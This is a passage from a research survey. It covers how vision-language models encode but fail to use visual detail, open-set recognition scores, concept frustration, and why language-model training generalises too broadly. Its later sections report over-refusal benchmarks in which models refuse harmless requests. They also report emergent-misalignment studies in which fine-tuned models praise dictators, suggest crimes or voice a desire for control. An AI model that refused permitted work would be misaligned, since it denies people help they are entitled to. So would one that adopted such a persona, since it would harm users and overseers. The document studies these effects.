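Probes can test this more directly. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) asked models simple questions about drawings, such as whether two circles overlap or how often two lines cross. Four leading models of the time averaged 58.07% accuracy over seven tasks. The researchers then trained linear probes on the image encoders of two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5-vision. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate on the circles and the crossing lines.

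In these two models, the encoders kept almost everything needed for the two tasks. But the probes were trained on thousands of drawings of exactly this kind, while the models had to answer without such training. The researchers couldn't probe the commercial models. They also chose these tasks for being among the simplest, so the result may not extend to fine details of photographs.

The same study contains an early case of answering from a category. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five overlapping circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. All four models counted five circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but three of them were almost always wrong with six. They did much worse on five pentagons than on five circles. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute the bias toward five circles to the Olympic logo, which has five rings.

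Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with their own visual encoders on six visual tasks. In one task, a point is marked in a picture, such as the tip of a wing, and the model must choose which of four points in a second picture corresponds to it. The full models often answered at chance level, even though their encoders' representations were good enough to solve the task. When the researchers probed every layer of the language model, accuracy stayed close to the encoder's, which suggests that the visual information is not gradually lost there. Adjusting the prompt helped only somewhat. They concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual representations.

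Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found that some visual information was lost and some was present but unused. In a test of artistic style, the correct information was present inside the model but missing from its answer in 33.3% of questions. LLaVA-OneVision 7B adjusts its encoder, SigLIP, during training, and the adjusted version did worse than the original on all six of the team's tasks. The language model then improved on what it received from the encoder, but on three tasks, all of which involved outlining objects, even its best layer did worse than the original SigLIP. Visual information also declined in the language model's later layers.

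CounterCount found that models paid less attention to the relevant parts when they were wrong, but *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that models often attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. Both can be true, because a region can get less attention than it does when the model answers correctly and still get more than other parts of the picture. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, too, highlighting the region improved accuracy without any training.

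### Whether having a name matters

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whether a vision-language model uses a detail it receives depends on whether it has a word for what it sees. A model that matches two bicycle pedals can identify each as "pedal" and compare the words. It can't do this for the joint between two tubes of the frame if it has no word for that joint. The paper is the most direct test so far of whether having a name for something determines if a model notices it.

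They used three matching tasks, each with four options:

- points on objects in photographs, which the researchers sorted by hand into those with a well-known name and those without
- faces, either of celebrities the model could identify or of people who don't exist
- shapes, either common ones like stars and circles or random squiggles

Models answered either at once or after writing out their reasoning. The researchers also took the language model's internal representations of the patches around the reference point and checked which of the four candidates had the most similar representations. Unlike the probes for circles and lines, this comparison involved no training, though the reported figure is for the best layer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would score 25%.

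| Items to match | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Comparing representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Points without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

The model did worse on the unfamiliar items in all three tasks. Reasoning helped more with named points than with unnamed ones, but it made the squiggle answers much worse. In one example, a smaller Qwen model described a squiggle as having a "roof-like" top, decided that only one option shared this feature, and chose that option, which was wrong. A description that loosely fits several squiggles does little to tell them apart.

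Shahgir and colleagues emphasise the gap between the last column and the better of the two answers. For points, this gap is 3.3 percentage points with a name and 13.7 without. For shapes, it is 0.1 percentage points with a name and 29.0 without. The gap was larger for unfamiliar items in nearly all the models they tested. The two exceptions, both in the task with points, were small models that performed little better than guessing.

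But the last column is also lower for unfamiliar items, so the lack of a name doesn't only affect whether the model uses the detail it encodes. This is clearest for faces. Without a name, the better answer dropped by 19.5 points and the comparison of representations dropped by 18.7, so nearly the whole difference was already present in the representations. The drops were 17.4 and 7.0 for points, and 42.8 and 13.9 for shapes. These larger gaps leave more room for detail that the model encodes but doesn't use.

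One reason may be that the unfamiliar items are harder to distinguish. A star differs from a circle more than one squiggle differs from another. Each model's set of known faces also included only 8 to 11 celebrities. An image generator produced the different views of each person from one example, and it may draw a famous face more consistently than an invented one. The researchers took the representations from inside the language model, so knowing a name may also make them more distinct.

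To see whether this happens, they translated the model's internal numbers at each layer into the nearest word, a technique called the logit lens. In Gemma 3 12B, a patch from a star gave unrelated words in the early layers, then words like "pointed", then "star", and finally "five". A patch from an unfamiliar shape gave "legs". The researchers then compared the sets of words that two items in the same picture produced, using the Jaccard distance:

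D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two sets of words. If the words for one shape are "star", "pointed" and "red" and those for the other are "circle", "round" and "red", the sets share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. Known shapes and faces had higher average distances than unknown ones in both models the team examined, which fits the idea that the language model separates familiar things by name.

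### Teaching names and teaching comparison

If missing names cause the errors, supplying names should reduce them. Shahgir and colleagues gave ten squiggles arbitrary names, using words for ordinary objects such as "anchor", people's names such as "Mary", and random strings such as "5F1FT3". They trained two small models on these names with questions about single pictures, such as "What is this shape called?" They then repeated the original test, in which the model has to match squiggles across two pictures.

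| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B, % correct | Gemma 3 4B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| People | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary objects | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Every kind of name helped both models. The Qwen model's written reasoning now used the name "bricks" for both the reference squiggle and the matching option, and the model chose that option on that basis. The names also made the representations easier to match, which supports the idea that a name changes what the model encodes as well as what it uses to answer.

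Some of the improvement could come from practice rather than naming, because the models saw many pictures of these ten squiggles during training and had to learn to tell them apart. The researchers compared them with the models before training, not with models that had practised on the same squiggles without learning names. The kind of name also made a large difference. Object names worked best for Qwen and random strings worked best for Gemma, so there is no simple rule about which names a model can use.

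The team also tested whether names are necessary. They trained both models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of pictures with squiggles of medium complexity, and then tested them on new shapes. Both scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. On mazes of moderate size, which look nothing like squiggles, accuracy rose from about 30% to 90.5% for Qwen and 99.3% for Gemma. On the most complex mazes, Qwen scored 62.8% and Gemma 81.1%, still far above their scores without this training.

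The models had no names for these new shapes. After the matching training, the Qwen model had higher accuracy but lower Jaccard distances than after it had learned object names. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that a model can use names to solve the task but can also learn to compare what it sees directly. On this account, the usual training encourages a shortcut through words, but the model's design doesn't require it.

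It is less clear how far this comparison skill transfers to ordinary pictures. Qwen's accuracy on unknown faces rose from 41.1% to 60.4%. Its accuracy on named points rose from 36.6% to 52.3%, but on unnamed points it rose only from 32.4% to 38.1%. If the training had mainly taught the model to do without names, we would expect accuracy on unnamed points to improve at least as much as on named ones.

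### How many errors come from unused detail

In *Encoded but Unused* (October 2026), Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues estimated what share of a model's errors involve detail the model had encoded. They used more than 6,000 images and questions about an object's attributes, such as its colour, material or shape. For each error, they used a probe called VELens to search the model's layers for evidence of both the right object and the right attribute. If the probe found both, they counted the error as a failure to use the evidence.

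A probe can be wrong, though, and a single percentage would hide this. Suppose a probe never misses evidence that is there, but also reports evidence in 30% of the cases where there is none. If it reports evidence in 84% of a model's errors, the true share u satisfies

0.84 = u + 0.3(1 − u)

so u is about 0.77. Veikherman and colleagues derived bounds that allow for an imperfect probe.

| Model | Estimated share of errors with the evidence encoded | Lower bound |
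|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

Even by the lower bounds, both models had encoded the evidence in most of the cases they got wrong. The evidence may have been missing in a substantial minority of errors, up to 39% for the Qwen model. Both models are fairly small and date from before 2026. The share of errors with encoded evidence may be lower for counting tasks like those in CounterCount, because an object's colour is probably easier to encode than the number of legs on a spider.

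A model can also fail because it never forms a visual representation. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each there were. Models trained on images could count the shapes fairly well in the finished picture, but with only the code they did no better than the text-only language models they were built from. Probes also detected no more visual structure in the image-trained models' representations of the code than in those of the text-only models.

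Redirecting attention wouldn't help here, because the model has no additional visual detail to attend to. Singh and colleagues instead trained a model to produce, from the code alone, the representations it would have if it also saw the picture. The model then counted better from code, even though its training included no counting questions, and it also improved on drawings more complex than those it had trained on.

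## What happens when an input fits none of the learned concepts

A classifier trained on a fixed list of labels gives one of those labels to every input, even one that fits none. A mushroom app trained on three species will give one of their names to a fourth species, or to a photo of a tennis ball. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from the known classes while flagging inputs from outside them. These unknown inputs differ from hidden subgroups, which do belong to a known class.

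The usual approach is to compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score is too low. A classifier's last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Two common scores are the highest logit and the highest probability. They can disagree, as in this invented example with three known species:

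| Photograph | Logits | Highest logit | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known species | 9, 5, 1 | 9 | 0.98 |
| An unknown species | 4, 0, −4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| A tennis ball | 2, 1.5, 1 | 2 | 0.51 |

If the app flags any probability below 0.9, it catches only the tennis ball. If it flags any logit below 6, it also catches the unknown species. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 5 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on the highest probability helped somewhat, but that networks still accepted "fooling images", which people construct to get confident answers.

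Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* that simple scores such as the highest logit rival specialised methods when the classifier is accurate. In *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared methods on TinyImageNet, a benchmark where a classifier learns 20 classes and must flag images from 180 others. The highest logit reached an AUC of 0.830, and their own specialised training method reached 0.836.

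Large foundation models recognise many more things, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar to them. *Know Yourself Better* (2024) attributes this mostly to web-scale training data, not to any reliable ability to identify inputs that fit none of their learned concepts.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Why does the highest logit work? Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, start from how a network computes it. Apart from a constant, the logit for class k is a weighted sum of features:

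ℓₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ zⱼ

Here zⱼ is how strongly feature j responds to the image, and wₖⱼ is how much that feature counts for or against the class. An unfamiliar object triggers fewer of the features that count for any known class, so all the logits tend to be low. According to the hypothesis, the score falls mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects a new one.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features each image activated above a set level. Images from the six training classes activated about ten features on average, and images from the other four classes activated about six.

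They also trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. To find out which features depended on the object rather than the background, they blurred only the object and recorded which features changed. In the held-out image with the lowest score, missing familiar features lowered the logit by 6.23 compared with a typical image of the predicted class. Features that are normally absent from that class and count against it lowered the logit by another 1.11, and the two remaining types of feature together lowered it by 0.18. Across all 857 images of held-out objects, missing familiar features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

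This analysis may understate the role of new features. It sorts features by how they respond when an object of the known class is blurred, so it leaves out any feature that such objects hardly affect, which could include features that respond only to other objects. The detector was also weak on these images, with an AUC of 0.67.

Dietterich and Guyer then tested three predictions:

- **The highest logit should beat a distance measure that uses all features.** The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's representation lies from the nearest class average. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was 0.597, compared with 0.883 for the highest logit.
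- **Hiding a known object should cause a false alarm.** Blurring the known objects, but not the unfamiliar ones, reduced the AUC from 0.671 to 0.540, close to guessing.
- **Training on extra classes should help.** Adding 80 classes to the 10 known ones in a CIFAR-100 experiment raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the 10 original logits.

The blurring result supports the hypothesis most directly. The Mahalanobis method could do badly for other reasons, such as assuming that all classes have the same spread. Extra classes could also teach a network features that respond to new objects, although the held-out images still triggered fewer features than the known ones after this training.

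The hypothesis also suggests that outsiders resembling a known class will be hard to flag, because they share many of its features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". *Know Yourself Better* proposes that networks learn a wider range of object features, such as the shapes of ears and tails, and reports that networks with more varied features tend to do better.

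### A new object beside a familiar one

If the score measures only whether familiar features are missing, a new object should go unnoticed when a familiar one is also in the picture. For example, if three features typical of dogs each respond with a strength of 3 and have a weight of 1, the logit for "dog" is 9. If an unfamiliar robot next to the dog triggers none of the network's features, the logit is still 9 and the picture passes as familiar. The logit would fall only if the robot covered part of the dog or triggered features that count against "dog".

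Dietterich and Guyer state this consequence but do not test it. They suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) presents a system that locates objects and marks some as unknown. Its developers noticed that it had trouble with small unknown objects near larger known ones, but did not measure how often this happened.

Small defects in manufactured products provide a closer test, because most of a defective product looks normal. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) compares several methods on MVTec, a set of images of such products. FITYMI, which compares an embedding of the whole image with embeddings of normal images, had an AUC of 0.864. PatchCore, which compares small regions with stored regions of normal products, reached 0.991. On CIFAR-10, where the whole object is unfamiliar, FITYMI did better, with an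 AUC of 0.991 compared with 0.672 for PatchCore.

This fits the prediction, because a scratch barely changes the summary of a whole bottle but removes most of the familiar features from the small region it covers. PatchCore therefore succeeds by detecting that familiar features are missing, but in small regions rather than across the whole image. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

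### Measuring what the network leaves unexplained

Sivaprasad and Fritz tried to measure novelty itself, by estimating how much of an input a network fails to account for. They used a B-cos network, a design whose whole calculation for a given input reduces to a single set of weights. These weights serve as an explanation of the output, and they have the same format as the input, so one can compare the two:

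novelty(x) = 1 − cos(explanation(x), x)

If the input is (3, 4) and the explanation is (3, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the novelty is 0.4. If the explanation points in the same direction as the input, the novelty is 0. The method adds the weighted novelty to a familiarity score, which is the sum of the distances from the input's embedding to the two nearest embeddings of normal training images.

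On MVTec, the combined method scored 0.893, better than FITYMI but far below PatchCore. The individual results on eight datasets average out to a gain over FITYMI of about 0.7 percentage points, although the paper claims more than 2.5. The abstract also reports up to 40% fewer missed anomalies, but the description of that experiment sometimes calls these errors false alarms.

A comparison within the same network is more informative. Sivaprasad and Fritz treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as normal and a similar CIFAR-100 class as the anomaly. Adding the novelty score raised the average result from 0.886 to 0.918. With dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomaly, the result rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

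For differences between categories, the method compares the explanation with a late layer's representation instead of the image. It can therefore detect features that the network encodes but its final step ignores. It can't detect details that earlier layers have lost.

### COSTARR

The last layer of a classifier can suppress evidence that an input is unfamiliar, even when the representation contains that evidence. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, call this the attenuation hypothesis. Training a classifier to separate the known classes gives many features a small weight for any particular class. An unfamiliar image may activate those features strongly, but the small weights mean they contribute almost nothing to the class's logit.

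Suppose a typical dog has the features (4, 4, 0) and the weights for "dog" are (1, 1, 0.01). The dog's logit is 8. An unfamiliar animal with the features (4, 4, 6) gets a slightly higher logit, 8.06, even though its third feature is very different from the dog's.

COSTARR is a scoring method that works on an already trained network. It joins the features before weighting to the same features after weighting, and compares this longer row of numbers, C(x), with its average μ over correctly classified training images of the predicted class:

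score(x) = λ(x) · ½ [1 + cos(C(x), μ)]

Here λ(x) is the highest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the typical dog in the example is also the class average, the cosine similarity is 1 for the dog and 0.8 for the unfamiliar animal. The part of the score after λ(x) is then 1 for the dog and 0.9 for the unfamiliar animal.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the method on five networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They set each method's threshold on separate data, then measured its overall accuracy at classifying known images and rejecting unknown ones. The table gives the results for NINCO, a set of images designed to contain no ImageNet classes.

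| Network | Highest logit | Best of five earlier methods | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.641 | 0.675 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.692 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.721 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR was best on every network, by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

The role of the suppressed features in these gains is less clear. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the method, using a measure that averages over all thresholds. For Hiera-H on NINCO, the highest logit scored 0.706 and the full method 0.812, but a version using only the weighted features scored 0.807. In that network, most of the gain seems to come from comparing the pattern of features with a class average instead of adding the features up. ResNet-50 fits the hypothesis better, since the weighted features alone scored 0.365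 and the unweighted ones 0.681.

The quality of the test images matters as much as these small differences. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit that found an overlap of more than 40% between ImageNet and a widely used set of "unknown" images, so tests that use this set can count correct answers as errors. Dietterich and Guyer's ImageNet tests appear to have used the same set. Averages can also hide large differences between known classes, as *GHOST* shows for open-set recognition.

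### Concept frustration

A missing concept can also show up in the relations among concepts a model already has. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But if distances are measured along a sphere through the traveller's position, going deeper shortens both. The traveller has no concept of depth, so this seems to contradict the usual relation between the two distances.

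The method looks for such conflicts between a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then a label from them, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the same embeddings. Each named concept has a direction q in the embedding space, and each latent of the autoencoder has a direction d. Two named concepts r and l are frustrated by latent j if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj · S_lj)

Z_rl is the similarity between the two named concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the latent. Suppose the two polar distances have a similarity of −0.6, and their similarities to depth are −0.5 and −0.8. The product of the last two is +0.4, which suggests that the distances should rise and fall together. But their similarity is negative, so the triplet is frustrated, with a strength of 0.4. The score for a pair of concepts is the highest strength across all latents.

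These similarities are cosines in a space weighted by the task. A separate classifier predicts the label, and directions count more if they strongly change its prediction on uncertain cases. The product aᵀFb replaces the usual dot product a · b. Here F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over those cases, p is the predicted probability, and g is the gradient of the logit.

Frustration does not imply a logical contradiction. Three arrows at 120 degrees to one another count as frustrated because each pair has a negative similarity, yet the arrangement is consistent.

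In 50 simulations of each world, the average frustration score was 0.198 for a round Earth and 0.126 for a flat one. Ordinary cosine similarity did not distinguish the two worlds. In a larger set of simulations, bottleneck models were 69.9% accurate when hidden concepts opposed the relations among known concepts and 71.8% accurate when they reinforced those relations. But the frustration score was also higher when hidden concepts reinforced those relations than when they were unrelated to the known concepts, so a raised score alone isn't enough to identify a conflict.

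Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and intensity as the missing one. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both rise with intensity. The second was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one.

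| Task | Frustration, two concepts → three | Accuracy, two concepts → three |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 → 0.005 | 72.8% → 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 → 0.006 | 63.9% → 75.5% |

Adding the missing concept reduced frustration in both tasks, but the reductions were barely statistically significant (p = 0.0488 for each). The gains in accuracy were not statistically significant. Each comparison used ten splits of one dataset. The splits' training sets overlap, so they provide weaker evidence than ten independent repetitions would.

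The method needs labels for the task, a list of known concepts with a value for each training example, and an autoencoder with a latent that at least partly captures the missing concept. In both real tasks, the researchers chose the missing concept beforehand, knowing that its correlations with the other two formed a frustrated triplet. They showed that supplying the right concept lowers the score, but not that a person who didn't already know the concept could identify it from the latent.

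## How broad categories make language models generalise too far

A concept that covers too much can cause errors, as can an input that fits none of a model's concepts. Developers train language models on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer. If a model represents several kinds of request or behaviour in similar ways, training it on one also changes how it responds to the others.

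A simplified model of refusal shows how this happens. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation of a request, and refuses if this score is high. When a training step corrects the score for request a, the score for another request b changes by

Δs(b) = η · e(a) · (z_a · z_b)

Here z_a and z_b are the two representations, e(a) is the error on a (the desired score minus the current one), and η sets the size of the step. Suppose one number in the representation measures violent wording and another measures whether the target is a person. "How do I kill my neighbour?" might be (3, 1), and "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, might be (3, 0). Training the model to refuse the neighbour question raises that question's refusal score by 10 units, but also raises the programming question's score by 9. If training includes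 both questions, with equal errors in opposite directions, the effects of the violent wording cancel, so the neighbour question's score rises by 1 and the programming question's score stays the same. A real network's representations also change during training, so the formula is only a rough guide.

The inductive bias probe could measure this spread in Othello because every game has a known board position. Requests in ordinary language have no known states like these, so researchers use pairs of similar requests instead.

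### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses requests it should answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as questions about killing weeds, buying a can of coke and stealing a car in a video game. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as one about killing a person instead of a Python process. Both sets are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

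With its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, full refusals fell to 14%, so the model's response to this category depended heavily on its instructions. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. A Mistral model with no safety instructions fully refused only 0.8%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

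Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to oversensitivity to particular words. But Llama 2 also fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that gave a safe context, such as a question about killing someone in the game Call of Duty. In refusing that question, it mentioned the distinction that should have changed its answer, writing that it couldn't give such instructions "whether in a video game or in real life".

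These models are long out of date, but the test suite *aiXamine* (2026) still uses the XSTest prompts. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. It reported that in tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

Refusal rates in independent tests vary widely depending on the requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within each set, the task stays the same, but the target is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one subject to stricter controls, such as a toxin. In May 2026, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Since a third of the prompts were benign, the model with the highest rate must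 have refused at least 84% of the benign ones.

The overall refusal rate doesn't show how well a model separates the three groups, so Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky requests.

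Refusals can also come from outside the model. In the protein test, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals depended on the service used to access the models. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that block some requests, and said in September 2026 that those for Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign cybersecurity uses. A refusal by one of these classifiers doesn't show how the language model itself groups requests.

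Models rarely over-refused on a different set of biology tasks. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gave nine models 1,490 requests each about laboratory protocols. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, refused none, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. The models were newer and the requests were different, so the result doesn't show how these models would respond to the matched protein prompts.

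### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model that refuses a harmless request may still represent it as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied this in three small open models. They compared a model's representations at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At each point, they computed the average representation of harmful requests the model refused and of harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which average a new request was closer to:

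s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here h is the representation of the new request and each μ is an average. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful ones.

Harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to the harmless average at the end of the user's text, but closer to the refused requests after the formatting tokens. The information about harmfulness therefore seems to appear before the signal to refuse. Removing the formatting tokens reduced Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

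The table shows how often the score at the end of the user's text, averaged over layers, gave the right classification when the model's response was wrong.

| Model | Refused harmless requests classified as harmless | Accepted harmful requests classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The evidence is strongest for Llama 2, where the score correctly classified nearly all the requests that the model handled wrongly. For the other two models, the score misclassified over 40% of the harmful requests they accepted as harmless, so a general bias towards "harmless" may explain part of their good results in the first column. In Llama 3, about a fifth of the refused harmless requests also lay on the harmful side, which suggests that the model merged these with harmful ones.

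Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals have different effects. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the models' representations tended to change the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same direction made models refuse ordinary requests.

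The directions for harmfulness differed more between kinds of risk than the directions for refusal did, so refusal is the coarser concept. This makes sense, because a model can refuse a request about weapons and one about fraud in the same words.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a much broader generalisation, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes.

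A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

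In the main control, the user asked for the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The effect mostly disappeared when models were fine-tuned on these examples, so it depended on the reason for the request and not only on the insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not produce the effect, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

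The teaching control works less well in some models than in others. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the teaching control.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on wrong advice in one area can also cause misalignment in others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect answers produced misalignment in all eight cases, while correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the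 misalignment is not simply caused by losing refusal training.

### The features behind the change

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activity on the test questions had risen most. They then added each one's direction to the original model's representations and measured the effect on its answers.

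The latent with the strongest effect was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. How much its activity changed also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others the researchers examined. Several of the other latents with strong effects were active on sarcastic text, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

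The models' bad behaviour fell into more than one category, depending on their training data. Models trained on insecure code mentioned a desire for control more often, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more satirical or absurd replies than those trained on subtly wrong ones, and a latent for sarcasm in fiction activated more strongly in them.

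Good behaviour also generalised. After 35 steps of further training on secure code, only 0.1% of the misaligned model's answers were misaligned. After 35 steps on correct health advice instead, the figure was 0.5%, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. So training on health advice reversed the broad misalignment more fully than the tendency to write insecure code.

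Such quick recovery may depend on superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Redescribing the training task

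The teaching control suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, which changes how the training prompts describe the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they tested it without that prompt, it no longer showed emergent misalignment.

The formula for spread suggests why. If the instruction already makes the model behave badly, the error e(a) on each bad example is small, so training changes the model little. The model can also associate the bad behaviour with the instruction, which ordinary requests don't contain.

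Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, supports the explanation based on error. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions without training a model on each one. But strong instructions can be hard to find. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to produce bad advice or broader misalignment in the original model, perhaps because it refused. "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the other wordings tried.

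Inoculation limits where the behaviour appears but does not prevent the model from learning it. The inoculated model became misaligned again when its system prompt was "You are evil", "You write insecure code" or even "You write secure code". The last two prompts have opposite meanings, but both mention writing code, which was apparently enough to bring back behaviour learned from coding examples.

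### Categories, characters or the cheapest solution

There are several explanations for why a narrow lesson spreads so far. The coarse-category explanation is that the model represents insecure code and other harmful behaviour in similar ways, so a change to one affects the rest. The persona explanation is that the model treats the training examples as evidence about what kind of character would write them, and shifts towards that character. The simplicity explanation is that a broad change is the simplest way to reduce the training loss.

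These accounts overlap. A persona is a broad category of speakers rather than requests. Wang and colleagues also combine the persona account with simplicity, since strengthening an existing persona makes the bad training answers more likely and so reduces the loss. But the accounts make some different predictions.

If coarse categories explain the effect, it should spread most between inputs that the model represents similarly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of this. The more the representations of training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted those representations, at least at the last token of the prompt. The representations of test questions before fine-tuning also helped predict how misaligned the answers would be afterwards. This could explain why fine-tuning affects answers to some questions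 much more than others. This evidence doesn't rule out a persona, because a persona may also affect some answers more strongly than others.

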